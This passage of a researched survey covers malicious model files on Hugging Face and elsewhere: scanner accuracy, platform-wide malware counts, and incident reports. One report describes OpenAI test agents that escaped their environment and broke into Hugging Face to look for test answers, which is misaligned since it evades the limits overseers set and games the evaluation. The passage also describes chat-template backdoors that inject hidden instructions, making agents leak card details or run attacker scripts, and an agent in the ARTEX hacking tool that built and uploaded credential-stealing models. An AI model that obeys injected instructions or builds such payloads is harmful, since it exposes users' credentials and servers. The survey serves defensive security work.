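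Such requests are hard to check because loading an ordinary model can produce thousands of them. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli made an early attempt in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024). They loaded 12,973 models, searched the records for a few suspicious kinds of request and read the matches by hand. According to Ali and Case, 84% of the models they flagged were harmless. When Kellas and colleagues tried the tool on their own set of models, it raised no false alarms but missed 40 of the 84 malicious ones, partly because it did not treat reading or writing files as suspicious.

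Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, tracks which requests come from the model and which come from the software around it. It also runs the model on made-up input, because some payloads start only when someone uses the model. It then looks for 195 harmful patterns. For instance, reading a private key and sending it to an outside computer triggers an alarm, but reading the key alone does not.

ModelShield raised no false alarms on Kellas and colleagues' 252 harmless models, but it caught only 47 of the 84 malicious ones. Five more became detectable after Ali and Case installed software that the models needed. Some of the remaining payloads were for Windows, but ModelShield runs on Linux. Tracing can detect only what happens during the test, so it may miss a payload that waits for other conditions. ModelShield is also slower, taking a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.3 for ModelScan.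 Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of tool.

All results in the table are for the same 336 models. Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall, PyTorch's loader and the 2024 tracing tool. Ali and Case tested PickleScan and ModelShield. Both teams also tested ModelScan and got the same result.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught or blocked (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
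|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 79 | 16 |
| PyTorch's restricted loading | One permitted list | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | A permitted list for each library | 84 | 51 |
| 2024 tracing tool | Tracing, a few suspicious requests | 44 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Tracing, 195 harmful patterns | 47 | 0 |

Tracing can also use a list of permitted actions. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* describes a tool that allows only the actions expected at each stage (loading, use and further training). The tool's developers observed no missed attacks and no false alarms on 77,974 Hugging Face models, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 of the models that Kellas and colleagues had collected. They counted only attempts to compromise the computer as attacks, so their results are hard to compare with the numbers in the table.

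Qin and colleagues designed a scanner, DITTO, to provide the benefits of tracing without running anything dangerous. It follows a pickle file's instructions but, instead of running risky functions, inserts placeholders for their results. It then passes the relevant steps to a language model, which judges whether they look like an attack or the normal rebuilding of a model. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO detected all the malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones.

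No other tool in the table did as well on both measures, but the test set somewhat favoured DITTO because, besides Kellas and colleagues' models, it included examples from Qin and colleagues' own study of where existing scanners fail. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would mean about 700 false alarms for every 100,000 harmless models.

### Frameworks and platforms

Digregorio and colleagues examined the protections built into five machine-learning frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five platforms (Hugging Face, Kaggle, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub). The frameworks' documentation described 13 ways to save a model, seven of which offered some protection. Each framework had at least one method that lets a file run code by design. Of the platforms, only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploaded models.

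The team also tested Hugging Face's scanners against the six previously unknown flaws it had found in Keras and Skops. With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded a demonstration attack for each flaw several weeks after the flaws became public. The platform displayed results from four scanners and adopted the most severe as its overall verdict. It marked three attacks unsafe and two safe. The sixth never received a verdict because one scan did not finish.

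Both of the attacks marked safe were in the Skops format, which none of the four scanners supported. Users could not have told this label from one given after a real inspection. Using the most severe result helps when only one scanner catches an attack, but it also means that one scanner's false alarm becomes Hugging Face's official label, as happened when JFrog flagged the harmless Lambda layers.

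### Altered chat templates

A malicious chat template is harder for scanners to detect because it can consist entirely of ordinary text-handling instructions. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) from Pillar Security and Fujitsu measured how reliably such a template could control a model. They altered the templates of 18 models from seven families, without changing the weights, so that a hidden instruction would appear only when the user's message contained a certain phrase.

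Researchers asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the trigger phrase. When the altered template was used with the phrase, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. Accuracy barely changed under the other conditions, so ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the problem. In a second test, the altered templates made the models include a web address chosen by the researchers, with an average success rate of about 90% when the address was visible.

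The team repeated the tests with three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that run language models. The results differed by less than 5% on average, which is expected because every engine gave the model the same altered text.

Results with agents varied more. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% and 69% of attempts with two models but only 19% with a third. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four runs that triggered the instruction, and still completed the purchase as usual.

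Fogel and colleagues also uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, whose scanners raised no warning. The researchers later removed the models. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared. Comparing the templates with the originals would have exposed the change, but many organisations alter templates for good reasons, so a platform that flagged every difference would raise false alarms, as happens when a permitted list is too short.

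### What test sets cannot show about real attacks

Ali and Case found that 28 of the 84 malicious models in Kellas and colleagues' set, a third of the total, could not have hurt anyone. Of these, 23 ran successfully but did nothing harmful (16 only printed text, and four wrote harmless files), four were broken or incomplete, and one contained no payload, as Qin and colleagues independently confirmed. These 28 files account for most of what ModelShield missed.

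Whether a scanner should flag a file whose code only prints a greeting depends partly on what counts as malicious. A platform might reasonably block the file, because the publisher could replace the greeting with something harmful. But a high score on such files is weak evidence that a scanner can stop a competent criminal.

The way researchers find their samples also probably makes the tests understate how much malware scanners miss. Earlier scanning projects supplied 82 of the 84 malicious models, and a collection built this way cannot include malware that no scanner has recognised. Ali and Case's own collection has the same limitation. ModelShield detected all 41 malicious models that they found on Hugging Face, but they had used ModelShield to find them. The detection rates of ModelScan and PickleScan on those models, only 29% and 56%, are more informative.

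Several of these scanners are free to download, so an attacker can check a file against them before uploading it and keep changing it until it passes. The test sets don't reflect this because their files stay the same. None of the sets includes lure pages.

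## Scans of whole platforms: how common malicious models are

Researchers estimate how many malicious models a platform holds by scanning its repositories, because a test set can't provide that number. They have scanned hundreds of thousands of repositories at a time, and in one case every public model repository on Hugging Face. Their counts range from zero to 51,700, mainly because they counted different things.

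### Confirmed malicious code in model files

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) made an early count of malicious models in *Models Are Codes*, using a scanner called MalHug. The scanner ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by the Chinese financial company Ant Group. It covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets but could not access restricted models.

MalHug first searched for functions that can run commands, open files or use the network. The search returned more than 4,600 hits, 91% of them for getattr, the function that also causes false alarms in other scanners. None of the getattr hits was malicious. For the rest, MalHug extracted the surrounding code and checked, for instance, whether private data flowed into a network connection. Researchers then reviewed the suspicious code by hand.

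The scan found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. Of the models, 76 used pickle or a closely related format, and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. The dataset scripts were Python files that Hugging Face's software at the time ran by default when someone loaded the dataset. The scan ran for three months, but the publishers had uploaded the malicious files over more than two years, between March 2022 and June 2024.

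Ninety-one malicious models out of 705,991 is about 13 per 100,000. Nine malicious scripts among all the datasets is about one in 19,600, but only 6,578 datasets had a loading script, and among those the rate was about one in 730.

The 91 models include proofs of concept, which researchers upload to show that an attack works. These can be hard to tell from real attacks. One publisher uploaded ten of the 91, labelled them as research and warned people not to download them, but the models still connected to outside servers and could let someone on those servers control the user's computer.

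Two later projects ran the models instead of only reading their code. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* describes using the RE-MOAT tool to scan PyTorch and Keras files from 40,162 repositories last updated in 2025. The team could test 77,974 files; the rest needed extra software. RE-MOAT flagged 23 of the tested files, about 29 per 100,000, and the team confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious.

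Ali and Case used their tool, ModelShield, to scan models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They confirmed 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face, or 39 per 100,000, but classed only two as real-world malware. The others did things a model should not do, such as starting programs or contacting other computers, and many were probably tests. Ali and Case kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August, covering 224,164 models and finding another 105 malicious ones, again with only two cases of real-world malware.

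The count of 41 is probably too low. Ali and Case ran four other scanners on 10,000 models and confirmed that eight were malicious, but ModelShield had caught only five of those eight.

Ali and Case found nothing malicious among 30,000 models on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. At Hugging Face's rate, they would have found about 16, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But it may only mean that researchers prefer to upload their tests to Hugging Face. At Hugging Face's rate for real-world malware alone, they would expect to find fewer than one on the other two platforms combined, so finding none is not evidence that those platforms are safer.

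### Flags that nobody confirmed

By far the largest count comes from Protect AI, a security company that began scanning Hugging Face with its product Guardian in October 2024. According to its *4M Models Scanned* (2025), by 1 April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The four million in the title refers to versions, so a model with several versions counts several times.

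If each of the 51,700 models is one repository, Guardian flagged about 3.7% of the platform, roughly 280 times the rate that Zhao and colleagues had confirmed less than nine months earlier. Malware is very unlikely to have spread that fast. The rate is so much higher because Guardian treats a file's ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the code is for. Protect AI argues, correctly, that attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless, and a cautious company might well want such a rule. But Guardian's figure counts models with a risky feature, and Protect AI does not report how many of them were confirmed as attacks.

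JFrog, which competes with Protect AI, examined one pickle file that scanners on Hugging Face had marked as unsafe. The file's name described it as benign and any detection as a false positive, and JFrog found this description accurate. JFrog also reports in its documentation, *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, that Hugging Face marks some harmless models as dangerous and leaves some malicious ones unmarked.

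A team that included three of MalHug's developers presented research in June 2025 that found 1,574 Hugging Face models with suspicious lookalike names. The team compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded, looking for names that a hurried user might mistake for the real one. It called the 1,574 matches "potentially malicious", but found suspicious and harmful characteristics in only 10.4% of them, or about 164.

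The team also found 302 organisation names that resembled those of other organisations, and saw explicit malicious intent in 4.8% of them, about 15. So most lookalike names gave no clear sign of an attack, which is understandable because people on the platform routinely publish altered copies of popular models and keep most of the original name. Even the 164 are not a count of malware, because a misleading name can do harm without a harmful program behind it.

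### Chat templates and hidden programs in GGUF files

MalHug did not test GGUF files because Zhao and colleagues classed the format as safe from code injection. They meant code that runs when a file is loaded, and they were right about that. Only later scans looked for instructions hidden in the chat template.

In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson describes how the software company Splunk scanned the 156,838 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. Since a GGUF file's settings come first, his program could fetch roughly the first 20 megabytes of each file and skip the weights. Nearly all the models had a template, but most were duplicates, which left about 50 distinct templates to inspect. Hodgkinson found no malicious ones and concluded that the attack was plausible but that nobody was yet using it.

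On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who runs the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for chat templates that add hidden instructions and for GGUF files with extra data after the weights. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights. Düzgün also read 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

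Five repositories, all containing GGUF files, were malicious. Two carried a hidden Windows program, and the other three were designed to make AI agents run a harmful script. Two accounts were responsible for all five, and the three repositories aimed at agents held identical copies of one model, so the five amount to two campaigns.

Düzgün's analysis has some outside support. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found another copy of one of the models on Ollama by matching its digital fingerprint to the one Düzgün had published. That copy was still available on 29 November. Even a complete scan of Hugging Face would miss copies on other platforms.

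The result also depended on the date, because the two accounts uploaded all five models between 21 and 24 November. The same scan on 20 November would have found none of them. Hodgkinson's finding of no malicious models is therefore compatible with Düzgün's finding of five, though Hodgkinson would have missed a program hidden at the end of a large file on any date.

According to an undated web page for a project called *Canary*, there are 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models. The project uses a broader definition of "malicious" that includes templates that suppress content or change what a model says, some of which may have nothing to do with malware. The figure deserves little weight because the page has no named author.

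### Why the counts differ

| Scan | What it covered | What it counted | Confirmation | Number found | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, 2024 | 705,991 models | Malicious code, including proofs of concept | By hand | 91 | 13 |
| Guardian, to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | Any "unsafe/suspicious" issue | None reported | 51,700 | 3,700 |
| Lookalike names, 2025 | 1,020,755 models | Names close to those of popular models | About 10% looked harmful | 1,574 | 154 |
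| RE-MOAT, 2026 | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files | Harmful actions on loading | By hand | 23 | 29 |
| Splunk, January 2026 | 156,838 GGUF models | Malicious templates | Inspection of about 50 distinct templates | 0 | 0 |
| ModelShield, spring 2026 | 105,000 new models on Hugging Face | Harmful actions on loading or use | By its developers | 41, including 2 cases of real-world malware | 39, or 2 for real-world malware |
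| Malspark, November 2026 | 226,310 repositories with GGUF files | Malicious templates and hidden programs | By Düzgün; Hugging Face disabled all five | 5 | 2 |

Most of the variation in the rates comes from differences in what each scan counted, shown in the third column. "Unsafe" usually means that a file could run code, "suspicious" that it resembles an attack in some way, and "confirmed malicious" that a person has checked the file and agreed that it is malicious. Without Guardian's flags and the lookalike names, the highest rate falls from 3,700 per 100,000 to 39. Counting only what Ali and Case call real-world malware lowers ModelShield's rate to about two per 100,000.

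The remaining differences between the scans' results depend largely on which attacks each scan could detect. Of the 41 malicious models ModelShield found, 19 acted only when someone used the model. RE-MOAT's scan of Hugging Face stopped after loading each model, so it would probably have missed models like these.

Malspark's count of five is weak evidence of how common malicious custom model code is, because Düzgün searched for problems in templates and for hidden data. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that on 24 November, two days before that scan, Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories from a campaign that used custom model code to steal passwords and keys. Even if the repositories had still been online, a check of templates and GGUF files would not have covered that code.

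A scan of what is online today misses everything the platform has already removed, so quick removals make the platform look safer than it was for people who downloaded models earlier. Scanning uploads as they arrive, which Ali and Case did, reduces this problem.

These rates do not give a particular user's chance of downloading malware, because people do not choose repositories at random. Most repositories have very few users, but a malicious one that reaches the list of trending models may have many. The risk is probably much lower than average for someone who only uses well-known developers' own repositories, and higher for someone who searches for modified versions from unknown accounts.

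### Rare malware and false alarms

Malware in GGUF files is so rare that even a much more precise scanner than ModelScan would raise mostly false alarms. Five of 226,310 repositories were malicious, or about 0.002%. A scanner that caught all five and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would raise about 2,263 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 450 would be real.

The general rule is short. If p is the share of repositories that are malicious, d the share of those that the scanner detects, and f the share of harmless repositories that it wrongly flags, then

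share of alarms that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Because p is so small, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on f. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would still make only about one alarm in 46 real. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one harmless repository in 45,000. Even at ModelShield's higher malware rate of 39 per 100,000, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would be wrong in 26 out of 27 alarms.

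Running a second scanner on everything the first one flags is much more useful if the second works on a different principle. If the second also had a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, only about 23 false alarms would remain beside the five malicious models. In practice, scanners often make the same mistakes. When Ali and Case ran ModelScan and PickleScan on Kellas and colleagues' harmless models, both tools raised the same 16 false alarms.

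If a platform automatically blocked every repository flagged in the GGUF example, it would take down about 450 harmless repositories for each malicious one. That makes sense only if leaving one malicious repository up does more than 450 times as much harm as wrongly removing a harmless one. This may be true of malware that empties bank accounts. But the publishers of 2,263 harmless models would have good reason to complain, and software that depends on those models would stop working.

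A mistaken warning does less harm than mistakenly blocking a file, which is a good reason to prefer warnings when the evidence is weak. But warnings also protect users less, because users can ignore them. If users learn that 449 out of 450 warnings are mistaken, it is fairly reasonable for them to click past every warning, and those who click past the correct one get no further protection from it.

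A compromise is to hold each flagged upload until a person has checked it. At ten minutes each, the 2,268 alarms would take one reviewer about 380 hours. A large company could pay for that once, and would then need to check only new and changed files. The delay would annoy some honest publishers, but far less than a removal would.

Automatic blocking makes sense when the evidence is almost never wrong. The clearest case is an exact copy of a file already confirmed as malicious, such as the copy on Ollama. Blocking is also easier to justify inside a company than on a public platform, because the company needs only a limited number of models and can make exceptions for them. Protect AI's Guardian follows this division. Visitors to Hugging Face see its findings as warnings, while paying customers can have threats blocked automatically.

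### Downloads are not victims

According to Düzgün's headline, the five models had more than 2,400 victims. The article itself reports 2,428 downloads by 27 November and correctly explains that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. KIberblick criticises the headline for this reason and notes that nobody knows how many computers were infected.

These models did nothing harmful until a person or an agent ran a command, so downloading one was not enough to cause an infection. The two models with the hidden Windows program accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, and everyone who downloaded them before 26 November got a version whose template did not yet display the command.

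The number of people affected could be higher than the download count, which Faisal treats as an upper limit. The count covers only direct downloads from Hugging Face up to that moment, and a day later it had risen to 2,807. The copy on Ollama had another 173 downloads, and one download to a company's shared storage can reach many computers.

Many downloads are probably automated. Ali and Case caught one malicious model, disguised as a variant of a well-known small language model, within an hour of its upload. By then it had 126 downloads. That many people are unlikely to have found an unknown publisher's model so quickly, so the downloads more likely came from programs that copy or scan new uploads.

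Attackers can also inflate download counts to make a repository look popular and trustworthy. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI release that reached more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. According to Claw Times, HiddenLayer found that most of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository appeared to be automatically generated, and that the download count might be artificial too. The number of victims could therefore be anywhere from a handful to many thousands.

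### Who gains from a large count

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection. Protect AI's report on its 51,700 flagged models ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration of its Guardian product. JFrog (2025) announced that its scanner had found 25 malicious models that no other scanner on Hugging Face had identified, and that it eliminated most of the other scanners' false alarms. As a company entering the market, JFrog benefits from showing that its competitors miss some malicious models and wrongly flag harmless ones.

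Academic researchers and independent developers also have this interest, because a new tool looks more useful if it finds something. Splunk's scan is a partial exception. Hodgkinson promotes the company's software throughout his account, but he reports a count of zero, which has little marketing value.

These companies have found real malware, and their counts may be right, but their commercial motive makes it important that other people can check them. Zhao and colleagues published their malicious samples. Kellas and colleagues' test set, which included several models from the same repositories, was also public, so other teams could find out how many of its supposedly malicious models were harmless.

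## Incident reports: malware presented as a model

The best sources on what malicious models would have done to a computer are security researchers' analyses of individual attacks, because a scan can count such models without showing their effects. The early analyses mostly describe pickle files, some of which were probably tests. The main cases of 2026 involved password theft and cryptocurrency mining, and most did not need pickle.

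### Pickle files, 2024 to March 2026

In 2024, JFrog searched Hugging Face for known attack methods and flagged around 100 models, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. A better documented case followed in February 2025, when the security company ReversingLabs described two pickle models that each contained a reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's computer and lets the attacker type commands on the victim's. Hugging Face's scanner, PickleScan, missed both because the files were damaged and it checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. Python doesn't check the whole file first, so it would have run the reverse shell at the start of the file before reaching the damaged part.

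ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to catch dangerous functions in damaged files. The models probably harmed few people, if any, because they were compressed in a way that PyTorch's usual loading function could not open. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial of a new technique.

JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* (2025) describes two packages that an attacker published on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install software, under a name that imitated Alibaba's cloud service. The victims were not looking for a model, but the packages loaded a PyTorch model file containing malicious code, which collected information about the computer and sent it out.

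Pickle attacks were still getting past Hugging Face's scanners in March 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that posed as a Qwen2 language model but held only a 10-kilobyte pickle file, far too small for a language model's weights. Opening the file started a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. After three days the repository had 108 downloads, and each scanner had either reported no issue or not yet scanned it. Hugging Face has since removed the model. The publisher's account name included "TestingSpace", so this may have been another experiment.

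### The false OpenAI Privacy Filter, May 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a downloadable model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an imitation named Open-OSS/privacy-filter soon reached Hugging Face's list of trending models. The security company HiddenLayer, which discovered the malware, found that the publisher had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a working link to OpenAI's document about the model. The important difference was an instruction to download the folder and run a script.

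The script first set up a dummy model and displayed fake training results, so a user would have seen roughly what they expected. It then called a function that was named like a file integrity check but fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it without showing the user. Because the command was on another site, the attacker could change the payload without editing the repository. The attack worked only on Windows. On Linux and macOS the command failed and the script suppressed the error, so those users probably noticed nothing.

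On Windows, the command downloaded another program, which asked for administrator rights if it did not already have them. This prompt gave the victim another chance to notice something was wrong. The program then made Microsoft Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus software, ignore the final payload. It started the payload under a name resembling an update for Microsoft's Edge browser, then deleted the evidence of how it had started it.

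The payload was an infostealer, a program that collects private data and sends it to the attacker. It stole saved passwords and cookies from web browsers, login data from the chat service Discord, cryptocurrency wallets, and credentials for connecting to servers. It also took a picture of every screen. The cookies were especially valuable because they keep people logged in to websites, so a thief who copies them can sometimes enter an account without a password or second security code.

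The attacker didn't set the infostealer to restart after a reboot, presumably because it needed to collect the data only once. HiddenLayer advises victims to wipe the computer instead of trying to clean it, and to use another device to change every password that was stored on it.

The infostealer also checked whether it was running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers often use to watch malware. Such checks are one reason tracing a program's behaviour can miss an attack.

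HiddenLayer found the malware on 7 May, when the repository was at the top of the trending list. The downloads and likes that helped it get there were almost certainly fake. The repository was still online when HiddenLayer published its first warning that afternoon, but Hugging Face had removed it by early the next morning. HiddenLayer did not report any results from Hugging Face's scanners.

HiddenLayer found six earlier repositories with an almost identical script. Another account had uploaded them on 24 April under the names of models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. One of the attacker's servers had also distributed malware that other researchers had linked to a fake package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript software. HiddenLayer thinks the two campaigns may be linked. If they are, the attackers may have had no particular interest in AI and added popular models to the things they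 imitated.

### A dataset that ran code on Hugging Face's servers, July 2026

A shared file can also endanger the platform that hosts it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws when the agents escaped the test environment and used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, looking for the test answers. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) explains that flaws in how the platform read datasets' settings let the agents see private files and then run code on Hugging Face's servers. A platform that opens uploads to process them therefore takes some of the same risks as the people who download them. HiddenLayer describes no tampering with the platform's public models, but the material it recovered came from only one day of a five-day attack.

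### False Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency, September and October 2026

The attacker in the next large campaign wanted computing power. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of Qwen2. The attacker hoped to reach people who run language models on servers with powerful graphics chips, which can also mine cryptocurrency.

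These repositories used custom model code. If the user had turned on trust_remote_code, the loading software ran this code before it loaded any weights. The attack did not depend on a flaw in that software.

The most popular of the repositories contained no model. A victim would presumably have seen an error message, assumed the upload was faulty and tried a different model. Meanwhile, the script had installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as part of the Linux operating system. The miner restarted whenever someone stopped it, and it removed any rival miners it found on the server. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, so deleting the miner would not necessarily have ended the attacker's access. Antipov passes on the advice to check the whole server for signs of intrusion and replace any passwords and keys accessible from it.

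A later version included a script that could break out of a container and take over the server running it. Many companies run models in containers partly to keep them away from the rest of the machine. A container may not isolate an untrusted model well enough, particularly if the server also holds valuable data.

Pluto discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts involved, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. By 31 October, when Antipov wrote, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular one, but a copy under another account was still available.

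Hugging Face's automatic checks had missed the threat. Antipov explains that the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not detect what the Python code would do. This is harder than scanning a pickle for forbidden functions, because ordinary Python programs often download files and start other programs, so a scanner has to determine whether a model has a good reason to do so.

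By 28 October, the repository without a model had 28,412 downloads, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto warns that these are not counts of infected servers. The attacker's income is a better indication of how much mining took place. Pluto estimated that the main wallet had received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. If each of the 28,412 downloads had infected a separate server, the attacker would have earned less than 20 cents per server, so most of the downloads probably led to little or no mining.

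At least one group of computers seems to have run the malware. Pluto saw nine machines, apparently from a single cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. Pluto suspects a Chinese-speaking criminal, based on comments in the code, the location of the control servers and the hours of activity, but has not identified anyone.

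### Two GGUF campaigns, November 2026

All five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found in November 2026 were advertised as "uncensored", which usually means someone has removed a model's safeguards. As KIberblick points out, such versions often come from someone other than the original developer, so users have to trust whoever altered them.

The larger campaign came from an account called Mir2k. On 22 and 24 November, it uploaded two models that worked normally but had a Windows program hidden after the weights. Their chat templates were harmless at first. On 26 November, the attacker replaced both templates, adding a hidden instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user pasted it into PowerShell, a Windows program for typing commands, the command extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

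The attacker changed the templates twice that day, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The command in the first version could find the model file in only one place, while the second version searched all of the user's folders. The attacker was apparently still working out how to make the attack succeed when Düzgün's scan found it.

Adding the trigger late helped hide the attack, but users who had already downloaded the files would never see the command unless they fetched the new version.

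KIberblick reports that the hidden program, which Düzgün calls ollie, collected passwords from the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers, although it could not read those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It could record keystrokes, copied text, the screen and the webcam, and it looked for two popular cryptocurrency wallets. When the computer was idle, it mined the cryptocurrency Monero. The program was built to stay on the computer. Windows restarted it every ten minutes, and forcing it to stop would crash the computer. KIberblick therefore advises people who suspect an infection to disconnect the computer from the network and leave the program alone until they can preserve the evidence and reinstall the system.

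The other campaign targeted AI agents. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", which most people would have typed sooner or later, the template in each of its three models inserted a false system instruction for the agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The script came from a hacked WordPress website, according to ThreatRoundup. Düzgün could not obtain a copy, so its purpose is unknown.

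The attacker may have put "cyber" in the models' names to attract people who use agents for security work, since they would be more likely than most to let an agent run commands. The model also had to follow the instruction, and Fogel and colleagues' tests suggest that models vary widely in whether they do.

ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus software nor pickle scanners flagged any of the files while they were online. The files contained no pickle data for the pickle scanners to inspect. KIberblick notes that Hugging Face, according to its documentation, scans only files under 2 gigabytes for viruses, and the more downloaded of Mir2k's two models had nine billion weights. A GGUF file for a model of that size is usually well over the limit.

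The models were still online when Düzgün published his findings on 27 November. Faisal reported the next day that Hugging Face had disabled them, so Mir2k's command had been live for about two days. Disabling a repository does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. KIberblick suggests that companies search their servers and shared storage for the files' digital fingerprints, since an employee may have renamed the files.

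### Credential theft by an AI agent, 24 November 2026

JFrog traced another campaign that month to an AI agent because the agent had infected its own computer. The agent was part of ARTEX, a Chinese-made hacking tool that uses AI agents to gather information about targets. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that researchers had found more than 1,400 exposed installations of the tool by early November.

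On 24 November, a new Hugging Face account published what looked like an adapted version of Meta's Llama 3.2. ThreatRoundup describes three ways the files were set up to run a malicious payload. Custom model code ran it if the user had turned on trust_remote_code. Two pickle files contained the same payload, and the chat template was designed to escape the limits that loading software places on templates. PyTorch's restricted loading blocks these pickle files, and Transformers blocks the template, but some servers process templates without such limits.

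The payload searched the server's settings for passwords and keys. It also tried to gain access to Kubernetes, a system many companies use to manage their containers, and recorded details of the server and its graphics chips. It then uploaded what it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company monitoring its network would have seen a connection to a website its servers used every day. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

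Fourteen seconds after the agent published the model, the payload ran on the machine that had built the model, apparently as a test. It uploaded the agent's own secrets to the public repository, including an OpenAI access key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog learned that the agent ran on GPT-5.4 and was also operating a phishing server. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent had built, uploaded and tested the model itself. The person directing the agent has not been identified.

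Five hours later, the same account published a second malicious model under a new name. It had no weights, so there were no pickle files for a scanner to flag, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The payload now searched for folders and databases that seemed to belong to one particular model-serving system, so the attacker may have had a specific company in mind. The same day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories, most of which were only tests. JFrog found no data from any real victim.

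### What would have stopped each attack

| Case | How the payload started | What the user or agent had to do | Would safetensors have stopped it? | Reported scanner result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two damaged pickle models, early 2025 | Pickle instructions | Open the file with suitable software | Yes | Not flagged |
| False Qwen2 model, March 2026 | Pickle instructions | Open the file without restricted loading | Yes | No issue, or still waiting |
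| False Privacy Filter, May 2026 | A helper script | Run the script on Windows | No | None published |
| False Qwen2 models, September and October 2026 | Custom model code | Load the model with trust_remote_code on | No | Not flagged |
| Mir2k's GGUF models, November 2026 | A command in the model's answers | Paste the command into PowerShell | Yes, in the form the attacker used | No alert |
| GGUF models aimed at agents, November 2026 | A hidden instruction to an agent | Run the command | No | No alert |
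| Models made by the ARTEX agent, November 2026 | Custom model code, with pickle and template alternatives | Load the model with trust_remote_code on, or use less protected software | Only the pickle files | No warning for the second model |

Safetensors would have prevented the older pickle attacks but would have done much less against the 2026 campaigns. Mir2k could not have hidden in the file, because the format does not allow surplus data. The chat template would still have worked, though, so the attacker could have put the program on a website and changed the command to download it, as the campaign aimed at agents did.

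Leaving trust_remote_code off would have stopped the fake Qwen2 models of September and October and the custom code that the ARTEX agent published. Users lose fairly little by leaving it off for a model presented as Qwen2 or Llama 3.2, because Transformers already includes the code for both. An unfamiliar publisher who asks users to run custom code with such a model should have a very good reason.

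Neither precaution would have protected someone who followed the instructions on the fake Privacy Filter page, since they ran the attacker's script themselves. KIberblick's advice to reach a model through a link on its developer's website would have worked better, because the link would have led to OpenAI's repository no matter how many downloads and likes the imitation had.

The campaign aimed at agents exposed users who had already let an agent run commands without approval. They only had to ask the agent an ordinary question for the attack to work. Requiring approval for each command would have given them a chance to stop the attack, although people who approve dozens of commands a day may not read every one.

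### Attacks that nobody reports

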